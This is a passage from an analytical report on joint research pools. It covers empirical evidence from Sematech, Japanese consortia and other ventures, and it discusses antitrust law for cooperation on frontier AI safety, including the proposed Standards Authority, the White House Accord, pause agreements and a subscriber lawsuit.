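Members who share everything are tempted to do less research than they agreed to, while members of an R&D cartel with low spillovers are tempted to do more. A pool that can set a minimum amount of research for each member, but never a maximum, can therefore prevent free-riding without being able to hold research back.

For this to work, members must be free to exceed the common level in their products as well as in their research. A maker that can fit a better fire barrier this year shouldn't have to wait for its partners. The pool can agree on minimum requirements for every battery and on shared parts such as connectors, but each firm should decide how far to exceed the minimum and when. The Commission made a similar distinction in the diesel case when it accepted the standard filler neck but not the agreement on tank sizes.

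Members also need the right to do research alone or with outsiders, including on questions the pool has rejected. This protects against a committee that avoids awkward subjects, as the tobacco companies' committee did. The drawback is that a member can keep its most promising ideas for its own laboratory, but the pool can still require it to disclose test results and accident records.

A right to publish helps because members cannot withhold published research to punish a firm that cuts its prices, and because regulators can see what is technically possible. The right need only cover safety findings, so a leading firm can still keep its manufacturing details private. Each member should also be free to give regulators its own view, even if it contradicts the pool's.

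Members should send researchers, not sales staff, to pool meetings and keep prices, customers and launch dates off the agenda. If the pool needs commercially sensitive figures, an independent office can collect them and give members only the totals. Schinkel (2023) suggests that authorities should pay more attention to whether firms could achieve the same benefit by less restrictive means. For a research pool, that means asking whether members could get the same results by sharing findings without agreeing on product features.

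Written rights are of little use if members quietly agree not to use them. An outside auditor could check each year whether any member had exceeded the minimum, worked alone or published inconvenient findings. If no one has done so for several years, the auditor should ask the engineers why. Leniency for firms and staff who report such agreements, as Daimler did, would make them harder to keep.

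## How research pools have performed in practice

Apart from the studies of collusion, economists have examined whether research ventures helped their members discover more. They cannot observe what the same firms would have found without a pool, so they rely on indirect measures such as research spending, patents and sales.

### Sematech: less duplication or less effort?

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, formed a consortium called Sematech to improve the way they made chips. The American industry was losing market share to Japan at the time. Sematech spent about $200 million a year, of which the US Defense Department paid just under half. Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also supplied about 220 of the 400 technical staff, who worked at a joint site in Austin, Texas,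 for 6 to 30 months. Member companies could still do whatever research they liked on their own.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared Sematech members with other US chipmakers. Their data covered 71 firms from 1970 to 1993 but only 6 of the 14 members, because they excluded companies such as IBM whose main business wasn't semiconductors. They allowed for each firm's usual research spending, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide changes from year to year. Membership lowered a firm's total research spending, including its dues, by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. If the reduction was 1.4 per cent, the six members together spent about $300 million less in 1991 than they otherwise would have.

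Irwin and Klenow conclude that the fall in members' research spending supports the explanation that Sematech let them share results instead of each paying for the same experiments. If Sematech had committed members to spend more on research that leaks to competitors, their spending would have risen by up to 1 per cent of sales.

A simple calculation in their paper shows how sharing could save this much. Let θ be the amount of a member's own research that a dollar of Sematech's research can replace. If 14 equal members each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government matches their dues, Sematech's budget equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ per cent of sales without knowing any less. After paying its dues, it saves

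28θ − 1 per cent of sales

For members to save 1.4 per cent of sales, θ has to be only about 0.09, which means that a dollar of Sematech's research replaces 9 cents of each member's own. The public paid for most of the saving in this example, since the same θ would save members only 0.2 per cent of sales without the government's money.

Members might also have spent less because they had less reason to make discoveries, like the two battery makers in the earlier RJV example. To distinguish this explanation from reduced duplication, one would need to know how much Sematech's members learned. Irwin and Klenow tried to measure productivity growth, but it varied too much from year to year to show any effect.

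The profit figures are also inconclusive. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms, several times more than a saving of 1.4 points on research could explain, so something else must have helped them. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 members how Sematech had affected their research budgets. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference to their total spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

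The comparison has other weaknesses. Members' research spending rose after Sematech began, from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales, but other firms' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. Some of that larger increase may have come from new firms that did a lot of research, which the statistical method is meant to adjust for. If other firms spent more to keep up with Sematech, the estimate exaggerates how much members cut back. A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. The judgement on significance seems too harsh, since seven of the eight main estimates were more than two and a half times their standard errors, but the estimates still can't show why members' spending fell relative to other firms'.

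Sematech also had trouble deciding how much to share with outsiders. At first, equipment makers that developed machines with its help had to wait a year before selling them to non-members. After non-members and the equipment makers objected, Sematech dropped the rule in 1991, although members could still get new machines six to nine months early. Meanwhile, it moved money from its own experiments to grants for equipment makers, and those grants grew from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips.

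The dues kept members from free-riding financially, but they favoured large firms. A company with sales below $100 million paid more than 1 per cent of its sales, while one with sales above $1.5 billion paid less. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Intel, by contrast, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production in return for about $17 million a year.

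### Japanese consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government had sponsored from 1980 onwards. It measured success by the number of patents each member applied for before, during and after the joint research, counting only the types of patent that the Japanese Patent Office identified as closest to the consortium's goals. It compared members with similar companies that had not joined.

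In the year a consortium began, its members applied for about 60 per cent more patents than non-members, even with earlier patents taken into account. Joint research is unlikely to have produced that many so quickly, so the companies that joined were probably already moving faster in those fields. A more believable estimate is that membership increased patenting by only about 5 per cent. It comes from a stricter test, which used patents granted in the United States and allowed for lasting differences among firms and consortia.

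The timing of patents suggests that members held some discoveries back. Members patented 74 per cent more than non-members five years after a consortium began, 14 per cent more after eight years and 86 per cent more after nine. Half of the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years, and many consortia had to own any patents that came directly from their research. A company could therefore keep a discovery for itself by waiting until the consortium ended before applying for a patent. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies did this, though they note that companies may also have needed time to build on the results in their own laboratories.

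Branstetter and Sakakibara also looked at which consortia did best. The table uses their estimates to show roughly how much a member's patents change when a feature of the consortium is one standard deviation above average.

| Feature of the consortium | Change in patents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members work on similar technologies | 14% more | Significant in every reported test |
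| Members compete in the same product markets | 8% fewer | Not significant in the strictest test |
| The research is more basic | About a third more | Significant, but based on managers' opinions in a smaller sample |
| The research is more centralised | 3% to 6% more | Could easily be due to chance |

Working on similar technologies stands in for spillovers, because companies can more easily use research close to their own. These results fit Katz's predictions about when pools work best. The evidence on competition is the weakest. In the smaller sample that includes managers' answers, members that competed more actually gained more patents, although that result could also be due to chance.

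Centralisation is especially relevant to whether a pool should have one laboratory or several. Managers rated it on factors such as whether the consortium had a central laboratory and how tightly its administrators controlled the work. The study found no clear advantage in centralising, so a pool with several laboratories may lose little. But the ratings covered only 53 consortia, and patent counts don't measure whether separate laboratories tried a wider range of ideas.

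A consortium's budget also had little effect on its patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara think design may matter more than money. But they did not know how much each company spent on the joint work, so they had to assume an equal split. Some companies also ran parallel projects in their own laboratories to get a head start on selling the results. Counting that spending might show that money matters more.

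*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found almost the opposite of the Sematech result: companies that often took part in consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. One possible reason is that the Japanese government tried to bring together firms with complementary skills, many of which did not compete directly. A partner's findings can then make a company's own research more productive instead of replacing it. Many of Sematech's members wanted to solve the same manufacturing problems, so they had more duplicate research to cut.

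### American ventures and their sales

*The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) used a survey of 397 firms in 142 ventures. The ventures began between 1991 and 2001 with support from the Advanced Technology Program, a US government scheme that paid half of their initial costs. The average venture had between five and six firms and a budget of $11.6 million. Almost all the companies answered the survey because their funding required it.

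By 2004, sales of new products had brought in only 9 per cent of the projects' initial cost. Only about a fifth of the participants had sold anything, though 42.5 per cent expected some sales in the next five years. To recover all their costs, including money that companies added later, the ventures would have needed future sales of about 13 times their sales so far, which Adams and Link consider implausible. Even the oldest ventures would have needed nearly nine times their sales so far.

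Most companies said that their partners' research complemented their own, and ventures with complementary research tended to produce more patents. But complementary research had no clear effect on sales, and companies seem to have developed their products separately. The more extra money partners put into a project, the lower a company's own sales tended to be, perhaps because the partners were rivals developing competing products. Companies whose most important partner was a customer were more likely to earn something from the research.

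About 31 per cent of participants also said that the venture's new intellectual property wasn't protected, and these participants tended to have fewer patents. This fits the earlier argument that members are reluctant to share what competitors could use against them.

But the evidence doesn't show that rivalry caused the poor sales. Few companies named a competitor as their most important partner, and doing so had no significant effect on sales. Adams and Link reply that a partner can become a competitor later. The government also chose to support research that companies might not have funded themselves because they expected it to earn too little, so low sales are not surprising. The study didn't compare these projects with similar ones outside the programme. Sales are also an incomplete measure of value, since a shared method for tracing battery fires could prevent hundreds of fires without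 ever producing a sale.

### A research body that its sponsors don't control

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how air pollution affects health, mainly to produce evidence that both carmakers and their regulator can trust. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980, and each has traditionally paid about half of its core budget.

Neither sponsor controls the results. The institute has an independent board, and a committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which plays no part in choosing or running them, reviews the findings. The institute then publishes the results and the reviewers' comments, whether or not the sponsors like them. The tobacco companies ran their research committee very differently.

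One dispute tested this independence. In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA used them to justify stricter limits. Industry groups and some members of Congress questioned the findings and asked to see the data. The institute arranged for a separate team to obtain the original data and repeat the analysis. In 2000 it published the team's report, which largely confirmed the original findings. The institute had therefore published evidence in favour of limits that many companies had opposed, even though the motor industry provided half its core funding.

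This is only one example, and the institute's task was easier than that of many research pools. A finding about soot does not help one carmaker take customers from another, and the scientists don't need to know how anyone's next engine works. A pool that tests products or studies accidents could copy the institute's rules, but companies would have more reason to resist if the work required revealing unreleased designs. Equal funding doesn't guarantee independence either, because either sponsor could threaten to stop paying.

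### Japan's joint laboratory and its two rival groups

Japan's Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project combined a single pool with competing ones. From 1976 to 1980, five companies worked together on the technology for a new generation of computer chips. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) describes a joint laboratory for basic research and two separate groups for applied research.

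| Part of the project | Companies | Type of research |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | All five | Basic technology that every company needed |
| Computer Development Laboratories | Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric | Applied |
| NEC-Toshiba Information Systems | NEC and Toshiba | Applied |

The five companies disliked this arrangement but accepted it to get government money. In 1971 the trade ministry had put six computer makers into three pairs to compete with IBM, but even partners often refused to cooperate. Leaders of the governing party later pushed for a more unified effort. The new arrangement kept NEC with Toshiba and added Mitsubishi to the pair formed by Hitachi and Fujitsu. It left out Mitsubishi's former partner, Oki, which was in financial trouble.

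The project cost about 70 billion yen, or $288 million at the exchange rate Sakakibara used. Sakakibara says the government provided 43 per cent of this in interest-free loans, while the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts the government's share at 60 per cent. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* supports the lower figure, reporting that the government provided 29 billion yen.

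Rivalry slowed the project at first. The companies took about six months to agree on a site for the joint laboratory, a wing of NEC's research centre. They spent about a year choosing research topics and limited the joint work to basic technology, where they had less to lose by cooperating. Sakakibara reports that they also argued openly about staff, budgets and equipment.

The laboratory's managers then tried to get the researchers to talk to each other. About 100 researchers, most on loan from the five companies, worked in six teams. Each of the five companies supplied one team leader and a government laboratory supplied the sixth, and no team had members from only one company. The teams reported results to each other once or twice a month and opened their rooms to everyone on Saturdays. Masato Nebashi, the managing director, also spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to hear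 their complaints. The researchers' own companies continued to evaluate them, partly because Nebashi feared they would otherwise feel cut off.

The two company groups had much less contact. Their laboratories were scattered among the companies, and Sakakibara found that they exchanged little information. The whole project filed more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them by researchers at the joint laboratory. Only 16 per cent of the applications named inventors from different companies. That still shows some cooperation, since the researchers all expected to return to competing employers.

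The project developed three kinds of equipment for drawing tiny circuits with electron beams, and studied how impurities affect silicon. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from about 70 or 80 per cent to about 50 per cent. Yasuo Tarui, who managed the joint laboratory and so was not a neutral judge, said that Japan had caught up with IBM in semiconductor technology. The project also benefited from an annual budget two or three times what the five companies might otherwise have spent on semiconductor research, and from a clear target, since everyone knew which IBM technology they were trying to match.

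The National Academies are less enthusiastic about the VLSI project than Sakakibara. They report that most of the research took place in the companies' separate laboratories, that the companies had difficulty trusting each other, and that the joint laboratory struggled to attract the best researchers because its goals were too short-term. Even so, Japan repeated the basic arrangement in two later projects on optical electronics, in which companies did basic research together and competed to develop products. Fujimura (*Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, 2009) adds that the government launched many more projects modelled on VLSI when the industry slumped in the 1990s.

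The VLSI project is reasonable evidence for sharing basic research while companies compete to apply it. It is weaker evidence on whether rival groups make faster progress than a single pool. Researchers in the joint laboratory worked in one building on general problems, while those in the groups worked in several places and closer to products. Either difference could explain why researchers shared more in the joint laboratory. *Competition and Cooperation* (2002), a comparison of VLSI and Sematech, concludes that the way companies competed affected how well they could cooperate, so the same arrangement might not work in another industry.

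### Two systems for stopping an oil spill

The oil industry has competing safety pools, although they share equipment more than research. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The industry had no system ready to seal a damaged well at that depth, and oil flowed for 87 days. The US government temporarily stopped most new deepwater drilling, regardless of the company. It then required companies to show that they could contain a blowout before they could drill.

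In July 2010, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would form the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to a new containment system. BP and several other producers joined later. A group of mostly smaller producers instead made an agreement with Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor whose ships had helped respond to the Deepwater Horizon spill. Their group, now called HWCG, could use ships that did other work between emergencies, so its members didn't have to pay for an entirely new system.

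The second group gave smaller companies an alternative to a system designed and controlled by the largest ones. It was also ready early. In February 2011, the government issued its first permit since the spill for the kind of deepwater well it had halted. The permit went to Noble Energy, which relied on Helix's equipment. The Marine Well Containment Company announced the same month that its interim system was ready. Both groups later lowered equipment to the seabed in drills for the regulator.

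Having two systems may also help if one is damaged or in use. But a drill can't show how well either would handle a real blowout. There is also little reason to think that rivalry made the equipment better, because oil buyers don't choose a supplier for having a better cap for a broken well. Both groups mainly needed to satisfy the same government rule, and that rule might have produced similar results with a single pool.

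Neither these cases nor the statistical studies compare one pool with several under controlled conditions. In the Gulf, the two groups had different members and budgets, and in Japan the groups also did different work from the joint laboratory. A fair test would need similar firms with the same total budget to work on the same problem, some in a single pool and others split between two.

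## Existing cooperation on frontier AI safety and the antitrust dispute

Frontier developers already cooperate on safety, but on a much smaller scale than the chipmakers did. None of their main arrangements has a joint laboratory or sets the members' own research budgets. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the companies share | Who takes part | Is it joint research? |
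|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Information | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | In part, when members exchange findings |
| AI Safety Fund | Money | Launched by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Joint support for research by outsiders |
| Model tests in 2025 | Test results | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, but a single exercise |
| Project Glasswing | Access to a restricted Anthropic model | More than 40 companies at the start | No, members use the model to repair software |
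| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Rules for testing and reporting | Planned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | No, unless it runs tests itself |
| White House Accord | Promises about internal controls | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | No |

### Information, money and tests

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to a standing research pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, according to McKay's *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*. Amazon and Meta joined later. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the Forum has organised several information exchanges among its six members, but that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all the smaller developers remain outside. The members don't share all their results, so the Forum is not strictly a research joint venture.

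The Forum's members have also avoided some subjects, including distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Just Security describes Chinese laboratories using deceptive methods to distill American models on a large scale. Each American company sees only the accounts on its own service, so the companies could probably detect more distillation by comparing network addresses and patterns of use. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that distillation had helped to cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Comparing suspicious accounts would be security work more than research, but the members' caution suggests that they might also be wary of a more ambitious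 exchange.

The Forum's four founders also launched the AI Safety Fund in 2023, with $10 million for independent research. Outside researchers do the work, so in that respect the fund is more like the Health Effects Institute than Sematech. It is also much smaller than Sematech, which spent about 20 times that amount every year.

In the clearest case of joint research, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that joint testing can reveal dangers that one laboratory would miss by itself. A second research director offers the same advantage, which in both cases depends on the two parties making different mistakes.

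The companies tested only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that regulators would look harder at work on unreleased models. Another, simpler explanation is that a company has commercial reasons to hide an unfinished product from its closest competitor. A change in the law would remove the fear of regulators but not the commercial reasons.

### Access to a restricted model

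When Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model could discover and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, it withheld the model from the public and gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and JPMorganChase. Madhavi Singh, who criticizes the project in the online publication ProMarket, writes that members could use the model only to find and fix flaws in critical systems, and would share sensitive information and best practices.

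Glasswing is a pool for defending software, not for learning how to make AI models safe, but it shows how a safety pool with exclusive membership can affect competition. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before smaller browser makers could, and CrowdStrike gained a tool that smaller security firms lacked. Singh argues that a court could treat the group's exclusion of outsiders as a collective refusal to deal, which may be illegal.

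Opening the group to everyone would have defeated its purpose, because attackers could have used the model too. Admitting any firm that met published security requirements might have been fairer. Singh says it remains unclear how Anthropic decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure.

### Standards and the White House Accord

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

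The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the name was tentative and that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both reports describe a plan, so they don't support claims that the Authority is already operating.

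李 describes the plan in more detail in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, which a US government centre already does. If it did and shared the results with all its members, it would be doing some joint research rather than only writing rules.

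The Authority's planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments, though they might add them later. Three companies would therefore be writing rules that could eventually bind their competitors. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes another project, the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards into practical checks that outside assessors can use, so even standards may come from more than one body.

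The White House Accord is a different kind of agreement. President Trump and six companies signed it in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and the companies later met to discuss how to carry it out and agreed on several dates:

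- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

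The Accord's signatories share a timetable, but each builds its own controls. The Accord could still help a later research pool, because members would already have auditors who could check what each one contributes.

### What US law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, condemning them without considering any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

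The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge the research ventures it covers under the rule of reason. Its definition of a venture includes theoretical work, experiments, tests of prototypes and exchanges of research information, so Felstead thinks well-drafted agreements on AI safety research could qualify. The act may allow the recovery of legal fees and, like the 1984 act, spares registered ventures triple damages.

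The limit on damages could be worth a great deal. If ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year for an AI service, and a court found that an illegal agreement had made the service 5 per cent less valuable, their loss would be $120 million a year. Ordinary antitrust law would triple that to $360 million, while a venture under the act would owe only $120 million.

But the act suits formal projects better than quick conversations. A company must notify the government of a venture to get full protection, and Just Security points out that engineers who discover a new danger often need to call their counterparts at another company immediately. The act also excludes agreements that restrict output. A pool could use it to study a dangerous capability, but not to agree that none of its members will sell a model with that capability.

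Until December 2024, companies could also look to the 2000 guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under which the agencies would probably leave a research venture alone if there were at least three comparable research efforts outside it. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had pooled their safety research, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI could have provided the three outside efforts, as long as their safety research was comparable. If all six members of the Forum had formed a pool, SpaceXAI would have been the only large American developer left, and the agencies would have had to decide whether smaller or foreign laboratories counted. Splitting the six into two pools of three would have raised the same question, since each pool would have had only the other pool and SpaceXAI outside it. A venture that failed the test wasn't illegal, but it lost the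 assurance the guidelines provided.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public for advice on replacing the guidelines, and mentioned new technologies and data sharing in particular. Several research institutes, including RAND and the Mercatus Center, urged the agencies to cover AI safety.

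Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. These letters often take months, but Singh notes that the department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together, so the government could speed up the process if it wanted to.

### The European research exemption

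In 2023, the European Union adopted Regulation 2023/1066, a new exemption for research agreements. Competitors generally qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent when they make the agreement. All of them must also have full access to the final results, both for further research and for use in products.

The exemption doesn't apply if the agreement fixes prices or, with some exceptions, limits output. It also doesn't apply if the agreement stops members from doing their own research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint work ends. These conditions are close to the terms that would prevent a pool from becoming a cartel, which include the right to do research alone.

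The three companies behind the Standards Authority would probably exceed the 25 per cent market-share limit in a market for advanced general-purpose models, though much depends on how the authorities define that market. Companies above the limit have to judge for themselves whether their agreement is lawful, and a regulator may disagree. Felstead quotes the EU's view that joint research is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute complementary skills. The results of the Japanese consortia fit this view.

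### Research and pace are separate questions

Two battery makers can share a better fire test while each decides when to launch its next battery. If they agree that neither will launch before 2028, they limit what customers can buy. AI developers can likewise share a test that detects whether a model could help make a biological weapon. If they agree to stop work on any model that fails it, they also limit what customers can buy.

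The next table ranks some forms of cooperation by legal risk. It draws on an analysis on the legal site Mondaq and on *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

| What the developers do | Likely legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share accident reports, weaknesses or defences | Low | Close to the cybersecurity exchanges that US agencies already accept |
| Test each other's models | Low, if they protect commercial information | Joint research that leaves release decisions separate |
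| Agree on common safety standards | Depends on the terms | Standards can shut out competitors |
| Discuss planned capabilities, investment or release dates | Higher | Competitors can use the information to coordinate |
| Agree to pause development | Highest | A court may see an illegal limit on output |

Felstead explains the last row with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work. When the other developers learn of the failure, they pause work on similar models. They all resume after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

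The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each one decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. A court could find a signed pausing agreement illegal per se. In a third version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

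A pause needs firm commitments to work, because a developer that stops alone may lose its lead. Each developer therefore wants proof that the others have stopped too. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same in a way it could verify. But the promises, inspections and penalties that would make such a pause reliable would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove an agreement.

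The Supreme Court has rejected an argument similar to one a company could make in defense of a pause, that the pause prevented a disaster. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that an industry cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

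Antitrust law therefore differs from the welfare comparison used earlier, which counted harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. A pause might reduce that harm by more than it hurts customers and still be illegal. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks because most of the potential victims have no part in the transaction, but no company can rely on that until a court has ruled.

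OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other project's consent to assist it. Felstead argues that the result might count as an agreement to limit output. However, the charter is so vague about when the promise applies that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

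Some plans are hard to classify as either safety research or agreements about the pace of releases. A 2026 executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the US government 30 days to review new models. If several companies wanted to allow 60 days, each might worry about losing customers to a faster rival. A joint promise to wait would address that worry, but it would also be an agreement to delay their products. The same difficulty arises if they agree to give new models only to trusted users at first to make distillation harder.

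### Do the companies need a waiver?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, brought the issue to public attention on 12 September 2026 with an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the developers, or at least to permit them by granting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not require it to take part, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

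Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Unlike a waiver for conversations, this exemption would not leave each company free to set its own pace, so an argument against one request may have little force against the other.

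OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomes federal safety rules but says the work can begin without an exemption or legislation.

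FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was much more hostile. Speaking for himself, he said that a request for regulation together with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He fears that leading companies will ask for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and then get permission to coordinate with each other. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a cartel in the name of safety.

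This objection has some force against the plan for the Standards Authority, because three leading companies would help decide which models need assessment. It has less force against a pool that publishes its safety tests for anyone to use. These tests could help newcomers, who can't easily afford to develop their own. Ferguson has not opposed all guidance on cooperation. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the decision to withdraw the old guidelines.

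Other officials think existing law leaves room for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

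Felstead accepts that much cooperation would survive a legal challenge but argues that uncertainty discourages it anyway, because a company's lawyers must weigh the cost of an investigation as well as the chance of losing. Felstead wants the agencies to say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and to describe forms of it that are legally safe. Congress could go further by letting developers limit output to deal with specific dangers, under a public process with time limits and regular review.

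Some evidence suggests that antitrust law is holding back cooperation. Meserole gave a specific example involving distillation, and Just Security reports that employees at leading developers often cite their lawyers' fears as a central reason for not cooperating more. But a company that would rather keep its findings to itself has an incentive to blame the law. Just Security acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, and according to Lehane, at least three companies cooperated without a waiver.

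The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of outside antitrust specialists whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, a concern that also lay behind the 1969 smog suit. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts or count how many held each view, so its article is better evidence of the arguments than of how widely they are held.

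### The subscribers' lawsuit and the limits of guidance

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions.

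The plaintiffs point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day of his essay. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories, who described intense pressure not to slow down alone and called for government support for a global slowdown of automated AI development. The plaintiffs object to companies deciding together to slow down, but not to each company doing so by its own choice.

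The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Public support for a slower pace could be part of one, but executives can hold the same opinion without promising each other anything. The statements in the news reports set no common release date or limit on training. The suit concerns pace, so a ruling against the companies would not by itself make joint safety research illegal.

The suit shows why guidance from the agencies would offer only partial protection. In guidance, the Justice Department and the FTC state how they intend to act. Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive, but it can't stop customers or state governments from suing. US cybersecurity policy also began with guidance. The agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote an exemption into law in December 2015.

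In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bipartisan bill that would do something similar for AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers serious risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It would protect companies that share information about these risks or help each other reduce them. It would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing a model, which makes it much broader than a waiver that covers only conversations.

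Under the bill, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address the listed risks. They would need internal controls to keep shared information from being used for other purposes, and would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger.

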